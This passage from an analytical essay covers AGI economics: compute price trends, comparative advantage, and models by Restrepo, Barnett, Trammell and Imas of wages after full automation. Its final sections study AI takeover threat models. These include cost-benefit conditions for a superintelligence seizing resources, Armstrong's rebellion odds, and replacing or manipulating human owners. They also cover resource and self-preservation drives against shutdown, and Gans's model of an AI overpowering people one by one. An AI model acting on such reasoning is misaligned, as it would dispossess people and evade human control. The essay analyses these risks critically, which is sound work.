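Compute is scarce in that buyers want more than they can get, but Smith's argument requires AI to stay expensive for the jobs that people do. In Hendrickson's terms, the ceiling on pay depends on c/A(j), so a high price for compute doesn't help workers if each hour of compute accomplishes more and more. Epoch's September 2026 report on prices measures something close to this ratio. The cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives one of the report's examples, in which the cost of answering a doctoral-level science question at a fixed standard fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

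If an employer would pay a person at most $20 an hour for some task today, a 13-fold annual fall in the cost of AI would reduce that maximum to $1.54 after a year and 12 cents after two. The fall may well be slower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a five- to tenfold annual fall with a different dataset. *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* (Hindustan Times) reports that the decline in Epoch's data averages 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and 32% two years later. Even at 32% a quarter, the $20 would become about $4.30 after a year and 90 cents after two.

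These figures describe test questions rather than jobs. Developers may train models specifically for the tests, and few customers switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears. Part of the fall in prices may come from competition, which reduces the premium a seller can charge for a new capability, rather than from lower running costs. None of the tests involves lifting or repairing anything, so people who do physical work have more time than the prices suggest.

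Compute might stay scarce for a physical reason, according to Econlib. Transistors can't be smaller than an atom, and shrinking them to that size would increase their density only about 140-fold, which is less than the cost reduction of the past two years. But that comparison suggests density explains little of the recent fall. According to Pplware, the price of computation fell only about 1.5-fold a year between 1940 and 2001, so better software and models probably account for most of the recent 13-fold annual fall. We can't infer from the size of an atom when those will stop improving.

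Econlib's other argument is that demand for compute grows faster than its cost falls. Usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, fits this. Agents there processed 14 times as much text in August 2026 as in February, although more than 85% of it was text they had already read. Growing demand can keep chip prices up, but so far it has not kept up the price of having AI do a given piece of thinking, which is the price that the well-paid jobs Smith describes depend on.

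### What the theorem leaves out

Ricardo's theorem holds only if both countries continue to exist, trading costs little and neither can take the other's resources. These assumptions are so nearly true of two neighbouring countries at peace that textbooks hardly mention them.

The hot dog arithmetic leaves out the cost of feeding the Sylvanians and assumes that a fixed number of them are alive and ready to work whatever happens. Yudkowsky's comparison with horses challenges that assumption.

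Each worker also occupies land and uses equipment that someone else might use better. If Freedonians moved into Sylvania's kitchens, they could make the 45 hot dogs there in 27 hours. Freedonia might then prefer having the kitchens to trading with the cooks. It has a reason to keep buying hot dogs only if it can't get the kitchens for less than the trade is worth. Yudkowsky makes this point about sunlight, arguing that comparative advantage doesn't imply that people can turn the light falling on Earth into more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could.

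As long as Sylvania keeps its kitchens, though, it can refuse every offer and go on working 50 hours, so trade can't leave it worse off. Humanity would be in the same position if it kept enough land, energy and tools to run its own economy, however cheap AI became elsewhere. This is the strongest protection the theorem gives, and it depends on owning property. Workers who own no kitchen can't support themselves without trade, and depend on human landowners who may earn more by renting to a data centre.

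The time it takes to trade would matter more as the gap in ability widened. If Freedonia were a thousand times faster, the hour it saved by trading would shrink to 3.6 seconds. It would stop trading if placing the order, checking the hot dogs and arranging delivery took longer than that. The reply to Smith predicts that this would happen in many jobs, since an AI could often do the work faster than a customer could explain it to a person.

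The same reply points out that most jobs use up something valuable besides labour. Suppose hiring a person to cut cloth for an hour saves $5 worth of compute, but the person spoils $8 more cloth than a machine would. Nobody gains from hiring that person, even at a wage of zero. People need only one kind of work in which the savings exceed such losses, and it would be surprising if none existed. But the theorem can't guarantee that such work exists, because that depends on the details of particular jobs.

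The textbook version also leaves out the time it takes to change jobs. When Sylvania starts to trade, it stops baking, which took 20 of its 50 hours of work, and its bakers have to learn to make hot dogs. Smith accepts that adapting could be hard. If AI kept changing which jobs were worth giving to people, workers might have to retrain again before they had earned much from their last retraining.

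Even if every assumption holds, Ricardo's theorem doesn't guarantee any particular wage. It doesn't determine where the price of a hot dog will fall between 1.5 and 2.25 buns, or whether the sellers can live on that price. Suppose the Sylvanians need all 30 hot dogs and 30 buns to survive and can work only 40 hours between them. They would need to work 50 hours without trade and 45 with it, so trade helps them but they still starve.

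## What would human work earn once machines can do all of it?

Ricardo's theorem doesn't determine how high wages would be, but Restrepo derives them in a model of a whole economy where compute can do every kind of work. Average wages in this model are at least as high as before AGI. In Epoch AI's January 2025 essay *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett guesses that wages will probably fall too low to live on within a century. Both use standard economic theory, and they disagree mainly because Barnett expects people and machines to compete for things in fixed supply, such as land.

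### A wage measured in compute

In Restrepo's model, people and compute can both do any task. The total amount of work on a task is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people working on it, Q is the compute running on it, and α is the compute it takes to replace one person. If α is 40 for plumbing, three plumbers and 80 units of compute do as much as five plumbers. AGI means that α is finite for every task. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy as part of Q. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit and that doubling the amount of every task doubles output, a property known as constant returns to scale.

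Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if the economy can't grow forever without either more of it or an endless rise in its price. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. He calls all other work supplementary, meaning that the economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of it and without an endless rise in its price. He suggests that this includes crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

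Compute is eventually used in every bottleneck. Suppose that only people grew food and compute did everything else. Compute would keep growing while the number of people stayed the same, so food would become scarcer relative to other things and its price would keep rising. At some point, the best use of some of the compute would be to grow food. The price of supplementary work doesn't keep rising in this way, so people may remain the only ones who do some of it.

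Restrepo argues that this is consistent with Ricardo's example, in which countries gain by specialising, because the example predicts only that at least one of the two countries will specialise. If Freedonia had a million times as many people, Sylvania could never make enough hot dogs for it, and Freedonia would have to make both goods. A hot dog would then trade for 2.25 buns, the number Freedonia gives up to make one, and Sylvania would receive the whole gain from trade. People who trade with an enormous stock of compute are in Sylvania's position, so their wage is the full value of the compute they save.

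Suppose, for example, that everyone wants baskets that contain one day's farming and one day's building. Before AGI, two workers make a basket a day and earn half a basket each. After AGI, machines can do a day's farming with 10 units of compute and a day's building with 30, so a machine-made basket takes 40 units. Someone who builds for a day frees 30 units, enough to make three quarters of a basket, so that is the daily wage. Everyone goes into building, because that saves the most compute.

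Output in this example is (Q + 30H)/40 baskets, where Q is the units of compute and H is the number of workers. Before AGI, an economy with no builders would have made no baskets, but now total output is the sum of what labour and compute each produce. With a million units of compute and 100 workers, the economy makes 25,075 baskets, of which the workers contribute 75. If half of them stayed at home, output would fall by 0.15%.

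In this example, wages would not fall if AI improved equally at both tasks. If it needed half as much compute for each, a basket would take 20 units and a builder would save 15, so the wage would still be three quarters of a basket. Each unit saved would be worth twice as much, offsetting the smaller number saved. Wages would fall only if AI improved most at the work people had moved into. If it became as good at building as at farming, a worker would save half of the compute in a basket and earn half a basket, as before AGI. The wage can't go any lower, because the task that needs more compute always accounts for at least half of the basket's total.

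This limit on pay also applies to supplementary work. Suppose the compute needed to replace a violinist for an evening costs $200. If violinists charged $250, concert halls would switch to machines. In Restrepo's account, people keep such jobs only because enough of them compete for the work to hold the wage below the cost of the compute that would replace them.

### How small the labour share could get

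Wages in the basket economy stay at three quarters of a basket while output grows with compute, so the labour share tends to zero. Once compute does all the bottleneck work, the share can't exceed

human compute / (human compute + all other compute)

where human compute is what it would take to replace everybody. Restrepo bases this on estimates of the brain's computing power, which range from 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second. For 8 billion people, the limits are as follows.

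| Compute in the economy (operations per second) | Maximum labour share at 10^15 per person | Maximum labour share at 10^18 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10^25 | 44% | 99.9% |
| 10^27 | 0.8% | 89% |
| 10^30 | 0.0008% | 0.8% |

The 99.99% in the table shows how much compute would have to grow before human work earned a negligible share of income. It isn't a forecast, since machines can't yet do all the bottleneck work, and wages today make up about 60% of income. Restrepo puts the current capacity of all computers at about 10^21, and reaching 10^27 would take about 20 doublings. By Restrepo's figures, compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. At that pace the 20 doublings would take 54 years, compared with 20 years at one doubling a year.

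The calculation overstates people's share by counting every baby as a full-time worker. It also assumes that a machine needs as much computing power as a brain to do a person's job. A superintelligence might need much less, in which case that share would fall sooner.

In *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether compute will keep growing. Restrepo assumes it will, but much of the past growth came from chips that did more for the same money. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–2018. If such gains ended, doubling compute would mean doubling spending on it, and the economy might stop buying more before it had automated everything. They cite an estimate from computer vision research that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation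 costs halved every year. The price of AI has recently fallen much faster than that, at least for answering test questions.

In an extension of the model, Restrepo lets compute do scientific research, which makes both machines and people more productive. Growth then depends on β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2, technology improves by 5% a year and output grows by 15%. His equation implies that wages would also grow by 5% a year, but labour's share of income would still shrink by about 10% a year.

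### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo gives a general argument that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level. If 1% of the workforce, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, they would produce 1% of what everybody used to produce, because of constant returns to scale. But competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move could increase output. These people's contribution to the AGI economy must therefore be worth at least as much as what they would produce in the zone, and the market pays them the value of that contribution.

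The guarantee covers workers as a group, not each individual worker. How wages change during the transition depends on whether compute or know-how is scarcer. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, pay can drop suddenly. For example, if only surveyors can do a task every builder needs, they earn a premium until someone writes software that does it. Their wage then falls at once to the cost of running the software. Restrepo expects that inequality could rise sharply in this case, because some people would still earn such premiums after others had lost theirs.

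Thompson and colleagues are much less certain that workers would gain. Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, while they start from today's economy, where much is already automated. They point out that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also doubt that AI owners with overwhelming political power would keep paying workers what their work was worth.

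The economists Benzell and Fradkin criticize the idea of the zone itself in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their podcast. Fradkin calls it "a ridiculous argument". Benzell compares it to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest and cut some wood to make a knife. He says a very powerful AI "might need that wood first".

Restrepo grants this point in his paper. The argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, and it fails if people in the zone would need other scarce resources that the AGI economy also uses. He still thinks AGI has limited scope to reduce the value of labour, partly because it would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, wages and rents combined would still rise, which would benefit workers who own land.

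Restrepo suggests at the end of his paper that large parts of the labour market might hardly change, because compute would go to problems such as fusion energy or defence against asteroids. He also says that people would lose the sense that society needs their work. He discloses that he has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, since May 2025.

### What happens when land runs short

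Suppose every basket also needs a plot of land, and there are 20,000 plots. Before AGI, the 100 workers made 50 baskets a day, and land was so plentiful that it was free. With a million units of compute, the economy could make 25,075 baskets but has land for only 20,000. One more worker would add no baskets, so the wage is zero and landowners receive all the income. People who wanted to leave and work in the old way would need 50 plots, and they would have to outbid the machines for them.

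Real economies can use less land if it becomes expensive, so the effect would be more gradual. Barnett uses a production function that allows for this:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land or any other essential resource that investment can't increase. AGIs that can do any job count as labour. In a competitive market the wage is aY/L.

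With illustrative values of a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, if AGIs multiply the labour force by 1,000 before anyone builds more factories, output rises 63-fold and the wage falls by 94%. Barnett thinks something like this could happen soon after AGI, because companies can add computers much faster than railways. If capital then also grows 1,000-fold, output reaches about 500 times its original level and the wage recovers to about half.

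In the same example, the wage halves while rents rise 500-fold, so an hour's work would rent only a thousandth as much land as before. Doubling A would let the wage buy as much general output as it used to, but it would also double rents, so the worker could rent no more land. Better farming would produce more food from each plot, but the machines would still be bidding for the same land.

Barnett expects technology to hold wages up for many years, and perhaps to raise them. He is pessimistic about what happens when progress slows, as he thinks it eventually must. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving much, each additional AGI makes land and energy scarcer and lowers everyone's wage.

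Something similar happened before the Industrial Revolution, when growing populations worked a limited amount of farmland and wages stayed near subsistence. When wages fell below that level, people starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AGIs would prevent that recovery by doing the work of the people who starved, and owners would add more AGIs as long as each one earned more than it cost to run. Barnett expects that cost to fall below the cost of feeding a person, since an AGI doesn't get tired or distracted and could do more with the same energy.

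Barnett puts the chance that wages crash below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. These are guesses rather than outputs of the formula, and he allows for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and a period in which nobody trusts AGIs to govern or manage. He is still broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people might live on investments, government support or charity.

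### When full automation raises wages

The economist Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that a kilowatt-hour of electricity would be very valuable if a robot could do a day's work with it, so the power company could charge a lot for it. He says people who ask why anyone would pay them a decent wage when a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour often overlook this. Cheap robots in one industry lower wages there, but for robots throughout the economy to lower wages in general, something else has to change too.

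He compares several production functions in which machines can make everything without people. The table shows results for three of them, with a single worker and the technology terms set to 1.

| Output from capital K and labour L | Wage when K = 100 | Wage when K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (√K + √L)² | 11 | 101 |
| K + L | 1 | 1 |
| √(K + L) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

In the top row, machines can work without people but work slightly better with them. The wage rises about ninefold even though the labour share falls from 9% to 1%. In the middle row, machines replace people perfectly and the wage stays the same, much as in Restrepo's model. The bottom row has decreasing returns to scale, so doubling both capital and labour less than doubles output, as happens when both depend on a fixed amount of land. This is the only row in which more machines make workers poorer.

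Wages can also fall without any shortage of land, if investors shift money from the equipment people use to robots. Trammell imagines an economy with robot-only factories alongside workshops where people use equipment. Investors put their money wherever it earns more. In a simple version where workers and equipment matter equally in the workshops, the wage is B/(4A), where A is the productivity of the robot factories and B is how much technology improves human labour. If A rises tenfold and B stays the same, investors move equipment out of the workshops until wages have fallen by 90%. A rise in B would offset this.

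Trammell criticises a better-known prediction of falling wages, from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They simulated economies that automate all tasks within 5 or 20 years. Growth was ten times faster than in a business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapsed as full automation approached. Trammell objects that how far wages fall depends on an arbitrary choice about which feature of today's economy to hold constant while machines become perfect substitutes for people. Another equally reasonable choice could give a completely different wage. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) similarly finds that labour income can survive near full automation if technology makes the remaining human work productive enough, or if capital grows enough.

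Barnett's forecast is consistent with Trammell's analysis, and in the comments on Trammell's post the two sets of conditions turn out to be almost the same. The remaining disagreement is about how much land and other natural resources matter. Trammell notes that they receive only a small share of income today, so he considers constant returns a reasonable approximation as long as the economy stays fairly close to its present state. But an economy run by superintelligence probably wouldn't. If output doubled every year, as Binder calculates it could, it would grow about 1,000-fold in ten years. Restrepo's guarantee therefore seems most reliable early on, while land and energy are still cheap, and Barnett's argument becomes stronger as machines fill the available space.

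### The case of the horse

Horses are the usual example of workers who became too expensive to feed. Their American population fell by 78% between 1912 and 1959, or roughly 3% a year. Horses could still pull a cart when cars arrived, but most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay and stabling.

A horse's wage is in effect its keep, and its owner decides whether to pay it. Once lorries could do the same hauling more cheaply, the number of working horses fell. This fits Barnett's argument fairly well, because the machine's running cost limited what a horse could earn, and the horse's need for food didn't raise that limit. Unlike people, horses own nothing, can't vote and don't decide how many young to have, so the example is better evidence about wages than about survival.

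Like the worker who spoils too much cloth, a horse that works for nothing can still cost more than it saves, because its cart slows down every lorry behind it on a busy road. Human workers might have the same problem, a possibility Patel discussed in a June 2026 interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind. AIs may work thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow, and companies would then design whole production processes around them.

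In what economists call an O-ring process, one weak part can ruin the whole product. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose that a machine makes a $1,000 product in 100 steps and gets each step right 99.99% of the time. About 99% of the products work. If a person who is right 95% of the time takes over one step, only 94% work. The extra failures cost about $50 per product, so nobody gains from hiring the person if they save less than $50 worth of compute on each one. Restrepo's formula leaves this out because it simply adds human work to the work of machines.

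American horse numbers have partly recovered since 1959. If that is because people enjoy riding, horses still provide something that cars can't. Imas makes a similar argument about people. He says a horse pulling a cart is only a means of moving the cart, and nobody minds if an engine does it instead. Human workers are different if customers value a service less when no human provides it.

### Paying for human company

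In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. These are goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. A machine might fill in a doctor's forms, read the scans and choose the treatment, and patients might still pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person. Imas also mentions that Starbucks tried running its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake and started hiring more baristas.

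Restrepo mostly rejects this objection. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI knew them perfectly, never got tired and was as skilled as the best therapists. He thinks enough compute can make up for any missing human touch. Thompson and colleagues reply that it can't in sport, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds would not be a better sprinter in the sense that matters to spectators.

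To explain why he expects this sector to grow, Imas starts with farming. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900 and fewer than 2% are now, although people eat more. Food became cheap, and since people could eat only so much, they spent the savings on other things. He cites research that attributes over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and less than a quarter to changes in relative prices. If AI makes manufactured goods very cheap, he expects people to spend more of their income on teachers, carers, performers and good waiters.

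Some evidence shows that people pay more for things made by humans. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, participants bid for art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised a print's value by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if AI was involved. In another of Imas's experiments, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product once they knew that randomly chosen people couldn't have it. These results concern art and exclusivity, so they are weak evidence about nurses or teachers, who have to serve many people.

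American household spending gives broader but less direct support. In 2022, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas estimates that nearly 50 million Americans work in such relational categories. But most of these workers also do things that machines can't yet do. Parents who pay a teacher today are buying company and instruction for their children, so their spending doesn't show how much they would pay for the company alone. Imas admits that economists lack this data and would need to ask customers about each task separately.

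In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell accepts that some goods need people by definition, as a concert needs human performers, but he questions how much people would spend on them. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in 1400 predicting that once automation gave everyone all the yoghurt, tents and horse transport they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Commenting on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that since the Dark Ages, rich people have probably spent more on human services than poor people have, but that society as a whole became hundreds of times richer without a similar shift in spending.

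Imas replies that performers are too narrow an example and that the many people employed in care and education count too. He claims only that labour's share of income won't shrink to zero, and says it may well fall. The number of robots alone doesn't determine that share. The world now has perhaps a trillion times as many transistors as it once did, yet research cited in the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026) shows that the share of spending on computing has declined. But the rent for Nvidia's H100 chip has recently risen above its level of three years earlier, because people keep finding valuable new uses for compute.

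### Who would be buying?

Patel objects that only people want a human barista. People pay each other for services but also buy goods from automated factories, and the machines in those factories don't buy coffee from people. Money therefore flows out of the human economy, which Patel expects to become a smaller and smaller share of the whole.

Suppose people receive $100 a year from property and spend half of all their income on each other's services and half on machine-made goods. The property income pays for $50 in wages, the people who earn that spend $25 of it on other people's services, and so on, until total wages reach $100. If people spent 90% of their income on each other's services, wages would reach $900. But if they had no property income and sold nothing to the machine economy, wages would be zero in both cases, because nothing would replace the money they spent on machine-made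 goods. Demand for people's services can multiply an income that people already have but can't create one, so wages would depend on people owning something that produces income.

Baristas could buy more machine-made goods than before even as their share of total income shrank. They would be worse off only if property income disappeared or if demand from machines raised the price of land and energy.

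The distribution of wealth also affects demand for human work. Trammell points out that people who never tire of accumulating machines will save more than people who enjoy concerts and massages, and will own most of the wealth in the long run. Mark Zuckerberg pays for martial arts instructors, but he leaves most of his fortune invested in Meta, which can use it to build data centres. Imas answers that the returns on capital would fall if people had all the machines they wanted, and that the rich would then spend more.

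This answer works less well if AIs own wealth themselves. Imas sees no reason to expect that an AI acting on its own wishes would prefer to deal with people. The AIs that accumulated the most wealth would probably be those that kept reinvesting it, for instance in more compute. They would hire a person only if that saved compute, and people who wanted to sell their companionship would have to sell it to other people.

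## Why would a superintelligence take resources instead of buying them?

People who can't sell their work could still sell or rent out what they own, but only to a buyer who has to pay. The case for expecting a superintelligence to take things instead comes down to a comparison. Let V be the value of a resource, such as a power station, when the AI uses it for its own purposes. Let C be the cost of seizing it, including any punishment the AI expects, and let G be what the AI gains by dealing with the owner. An AI that cares only about its own goals takes the resource if

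V − C > G

If the power station is worth 100 to the AI and the AI would lose 30 in seizing it, the net gain is 70. If buying a little electricity from the owner would gain the AI only 5, it does better by seizing the station.

The AI could also buy the whole power station at some price p. Its gain from dealing with the owner is then V − p, and the condition simplifies to C < p, so an AI that wants the resource itself takes it whenever force costs less than the price. At a price of 40, buying would leave the AI with 60, so it would rather take the station and keep 70. At a price of 20, buying would leave it with 80, so it would rather pay.

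In the game about the zinc, Thompson assumes that taking without punishment beats trading. The comparison gives a reason for this assumption and shows which quantities someone would need to know to check it.

### Hamburgers and cat videos

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrates how much V and G could differ in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. In his example, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, both gain. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

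Trade therefore saves the AI 10 joules. But if it seized the energy that the person used on that one video, it would have 10,000 joules, enough for 500 videos. It would gain more than it would from trade as long as the seizure used less than 9,990 joules.

Armstrong compares taking the energy with buying a video. He doesn't consider a deal in which the AI offers the same two hamburgers for the energy itself.

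| What the AI does | What it spends | What it gets | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a cat video | 10 joules, on two hamburgers | A video that would have cost it 20 joules | 10 joules |
| Buys the person's energy | 10 joules, on two hamburgers | 10,000 joules | 9,990 joules |
| Takes the person's energy | The cost of seizing it, C | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules − C |

The person should be just as happy with the second deal as with the first, since both give them the same meal for the same energy. The AI then gains from force only if seizing the energy takes less than 10 joules, or 0.1% of the energy it gets. So the example is good evidence that a very efficient AI would want people's energy more than their products, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse to pay for that energy.

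Greater ability makes both taking and buying easier, so it doesn't settle which one a superintelligence would choose. Better technology would make it easier to break into a power station, but also easier to make whatever the owner wants in return. An AI that could conquer a city with almost no effort might also need very little to give its inhabitants what they want.

There are still reasons to think an AI would often do better by using force. It has to seize a resource only once, though it may have to guard it afterwards, whereas people need food for as long as they live. Payment also has a physical minimum that intelligence can't remove, because a person needs roughly 10 million joules of food a day. Armstrong's five-joule hamburger is an invented figure, and a real hamburger contains about a million joules of food energy. Most people would sell a spare field for a good price, but not the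 field that feeds them, unless they trusted the buyer to keep feeding them. The price of that last field would be very high, so C < p is easiest to satisfy there.

### Long odds

An AI might try to take resources even if it would probably fail. In Armstrong's example, the person could make 100 videos a day and the universe will last for one day. The person's energy for the day is 1,000,000 joules, and a failed rebellion would lose the AI the 1,000 joules it would have saved through trade. The AI therefore needs a chance of success above 1 in 1,000 for rebellion to be worthwhile. Armstrong says it would rebel even with one chance in 50,000, which is too low by his own figures.

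Those are still long odds, but they assume that failure costs the AI nothing except the trade. If people could also impose a penalty P, the AI would rebel only if its chance of success q satisfied

q > (G + P)/(V + P)

With a penalty of 1,000,000 joules, equal to what the AI could gain, it would need slightly better than even odds of success to rebel. Without any penalty, a more efficient AI would accept worse odds, as Armstrong says, because trade would save it less. If it became ten times as efficient at both jobs, a day's trade would save it only 100 joules, and it would rebel with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

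Armstrong also expects an AI to accept worse odds if the universe will last longer. This is true if the penalty is fixed, because the penalty matters less when the AI could use the stolen energy for a million days. Even then, the odds it needs never drop below 1 in 1,000 in his example. But if the penalty is permanent shutdown, the claim fails, because an AI with a longer future has more to lose.

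Rich countries rarely invade their poorer trading partners, so why would a superintelligence be different? Armstrong answers that hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone by as much as a superintelligence would outperform humans. Much of a country's value also lies in its infrastructure and people, which an invader would have to rebuild and win over. Countries suffer damage in wars, dislike risk and seldom plan far ahead, and a government would struggle to persuade its public to support invading a friendly neighbour. Few of these reasons would restrain a single AI that wanted the land rather than the cities and had no public to persuade.

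### A better trading partner

Even an AI that wanted to trade might not want to trade with people. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire. Arnault would pay $77 for an Oreo cookie only if he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't get one for less from anyone else.

A superintelligence could create a supplier cheaper than humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, observe that the usual gains-from-trade argument assumes that AIs would lack either the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and replace them with a better trading partner.

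Suppose the field that could feed a worker worth $50 a day to the AI could instead hold solar panels, which together with a robot would be worth $500 a day. If removing the worker and installing the machines costs $100,000, the AI recovers its money in 222 days and gains $450 a day from then on. This is consistent with Ricardo's theorem, which describes how to divide work among a given set of producers, because here the AI is choosing the producers. It might still divide tasks between itself and the robot according to comparative advantage.

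Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that people already take resources from other species, for instance when they clear a forest to build homes. They also cite the economic historian Gregory Clark on British horses, whose numbers fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to below two million by 1924 as engines replaced them.

The argument depends on the worker being in the way. An AI that could put its robot on an empty plot next door would get the $500 and could keep the worker's $50 as well. It would have a reason to remove people only once they occupied something it couldn't get as cheaply elsewhere. That might take a while, since deserts are large and mostly empty. But if machines doubled their output every year, as Binder calculates they could, they would run out of convenient empty land fairly soon.

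Replacement doesn't always require force. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how AIs much cleverer than humans could ruin people while respecting their property rights, by manipulating them into bad decisions or selling them addictive substances. After enough of these trades, people would own almost nothing. This isn't taking in the strict sense, because the owners agreed to every sale and were paid, and a court that checked only for consent and payment would find nothing wrong. But the owners could end up much as they would if their resources had been taken.

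### Why indifference is enough

These calculations require the AI to have a use for the owner's resources and to give no weight to what happens to the owner, but they don't require it to hate people.

The second requirement is easy to meet, according to an argument that Sotala and Yampolskiy take from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Extra resources help with almost any goal. An AI that wants to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, which need land and electricity. An AI that wants to make paperclips needs metal, and factories that also need land and electricity. Both AIs could therefore use the same farmland. Staying in operation also helps with almost any goal, so both would have a reason to protect themselves from anyone who might switch them off.

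An AI could still decide that it had enough. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for a superintelligence that used a few gigawatts and then stopped. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer, and training an AI on harder and harder problems tends to make it more persistent. He adds that an AI with a hundred goals would have a reason to keep acquiring energy if more energy could always advance even one of them a little further.

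Even a modest goal might not be safe. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) reports Bostrom's example of an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. Designers could try to prevent this by telling the AI to stop once it is 99.9% sure. Yudkowsky doubts that such limits would last, because the easiest course for an AI that limits its own effort might be to build another AI without that limit to do its work.

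The weak point in this reasoning is the step from being persistent to wanting more resources. Yudkowsky's example of persistence is Stockfish, a chess program that plays hard for every pawn without any human emotion. But Stockfish doesn't try to acquire more computers, although they would help it win, because it searches only chess moves. A company might similarly train an AI to be persistent within a task and uninterested in anything outside it. It is unknown whether that would work for a system that plans across the whole world. An AI that understood how its computers affected its results would be harder to confine in this way than a chess program.

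The forum essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* disputes the conclusion more directly. It draws on game theory and evolutionary biology to argue that even a misaligned AI would be quite unlikely to subjugate or wipe out humanity, and would more probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. The patterns it relies on come from systems whose members are powerful enough to affect one another, which means C is large. This evidence is encouraging if people could seriously hurt the AI, but much less informative if they couldn't.

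### The jungle economy

Economists usually assume that people own things and exchange them voluntarily. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy in which strength replaces ownership. The stock of goods is fixed, and everyone knows how people rank from strongest to weakest. A stronger person can take anything from a weaker one. Using force uses up no resources, and people can't form alliances.

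The economy is in equilibrium when nobody would be better off taking something from a weaker person. This is the result if the strongest person chooses whatever they like best, then the second strongest chooses from what remains, and so on. Suppose there are three people and three houses, one by a lake, one on a hill and one beside a motorway, and everyone prefers them in that order. The strongest person ends up by the lake and the weakest beside the motorway, whoever lived where at the start.

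This outcome is efficient in the economist's sense, because no rearrangement could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. A market outcome can be efficient too. An outcome can therefore be efficient whether or not the weak do well, and one in which an AI took everything could qualify.

The weaker people in this example get houses only because each person can use just one. Piccione and Rubinstein limit how much anyone can consume, and they acknowledge that without this limit the strongest would get everything. They defend the limit as realistic for humans, who can eat only so much, but it is much less obviously realistic for an AI that can always add another computer.

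Gans applies the model to a superintelligence that makes paperclips. He proves that the AI takes every resource in the economy if it is stronger than each individual human and could still use a little more even when it already has everything. If it could be satisfied with less, people would keep the rest.

Today's paperclip factories need certain metals and couldn't use a forest or a herd of cows. Gans shows how an AI could remove this limit by spending some of its resources on learning to make paperclips out of other materials. It will keep doing so as long as each unit of resources spent on research gives it more than one additional unit to use.

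He also drops the assumption that the AI starts out strong. Rank people by their strength s, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and let f(s) be what the person at each rank owns. Reaching strength y costs the AI c(y). It chooses y to make the following as large as possible:

(total owned by everyone weaker than y) − c(y)

The AI keeps gaining strength until it can overpower everyone if each next person owns more than the extra cost of becoming strong enough to overpower them. In symbols, the condition is f(s) > c′(s) at every rank s, where f(s) is what the person at that rank owns and c′(s) is the extra cost.

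In a simple example, twenty people own 10 units of resources each. Overpowering the weakest person uses up 1 unit, the next weakest another 2, the next another 3, and so on. The AI takes from the nine weakest people, using 45 units to collect 90. Overpowering the tenth would use 10 units to collect 10, which gains the AI nothing, so it stops and the eleven strongest people keep their property. If overpowering each person used at most 9 units, the AI would take from all twenty.

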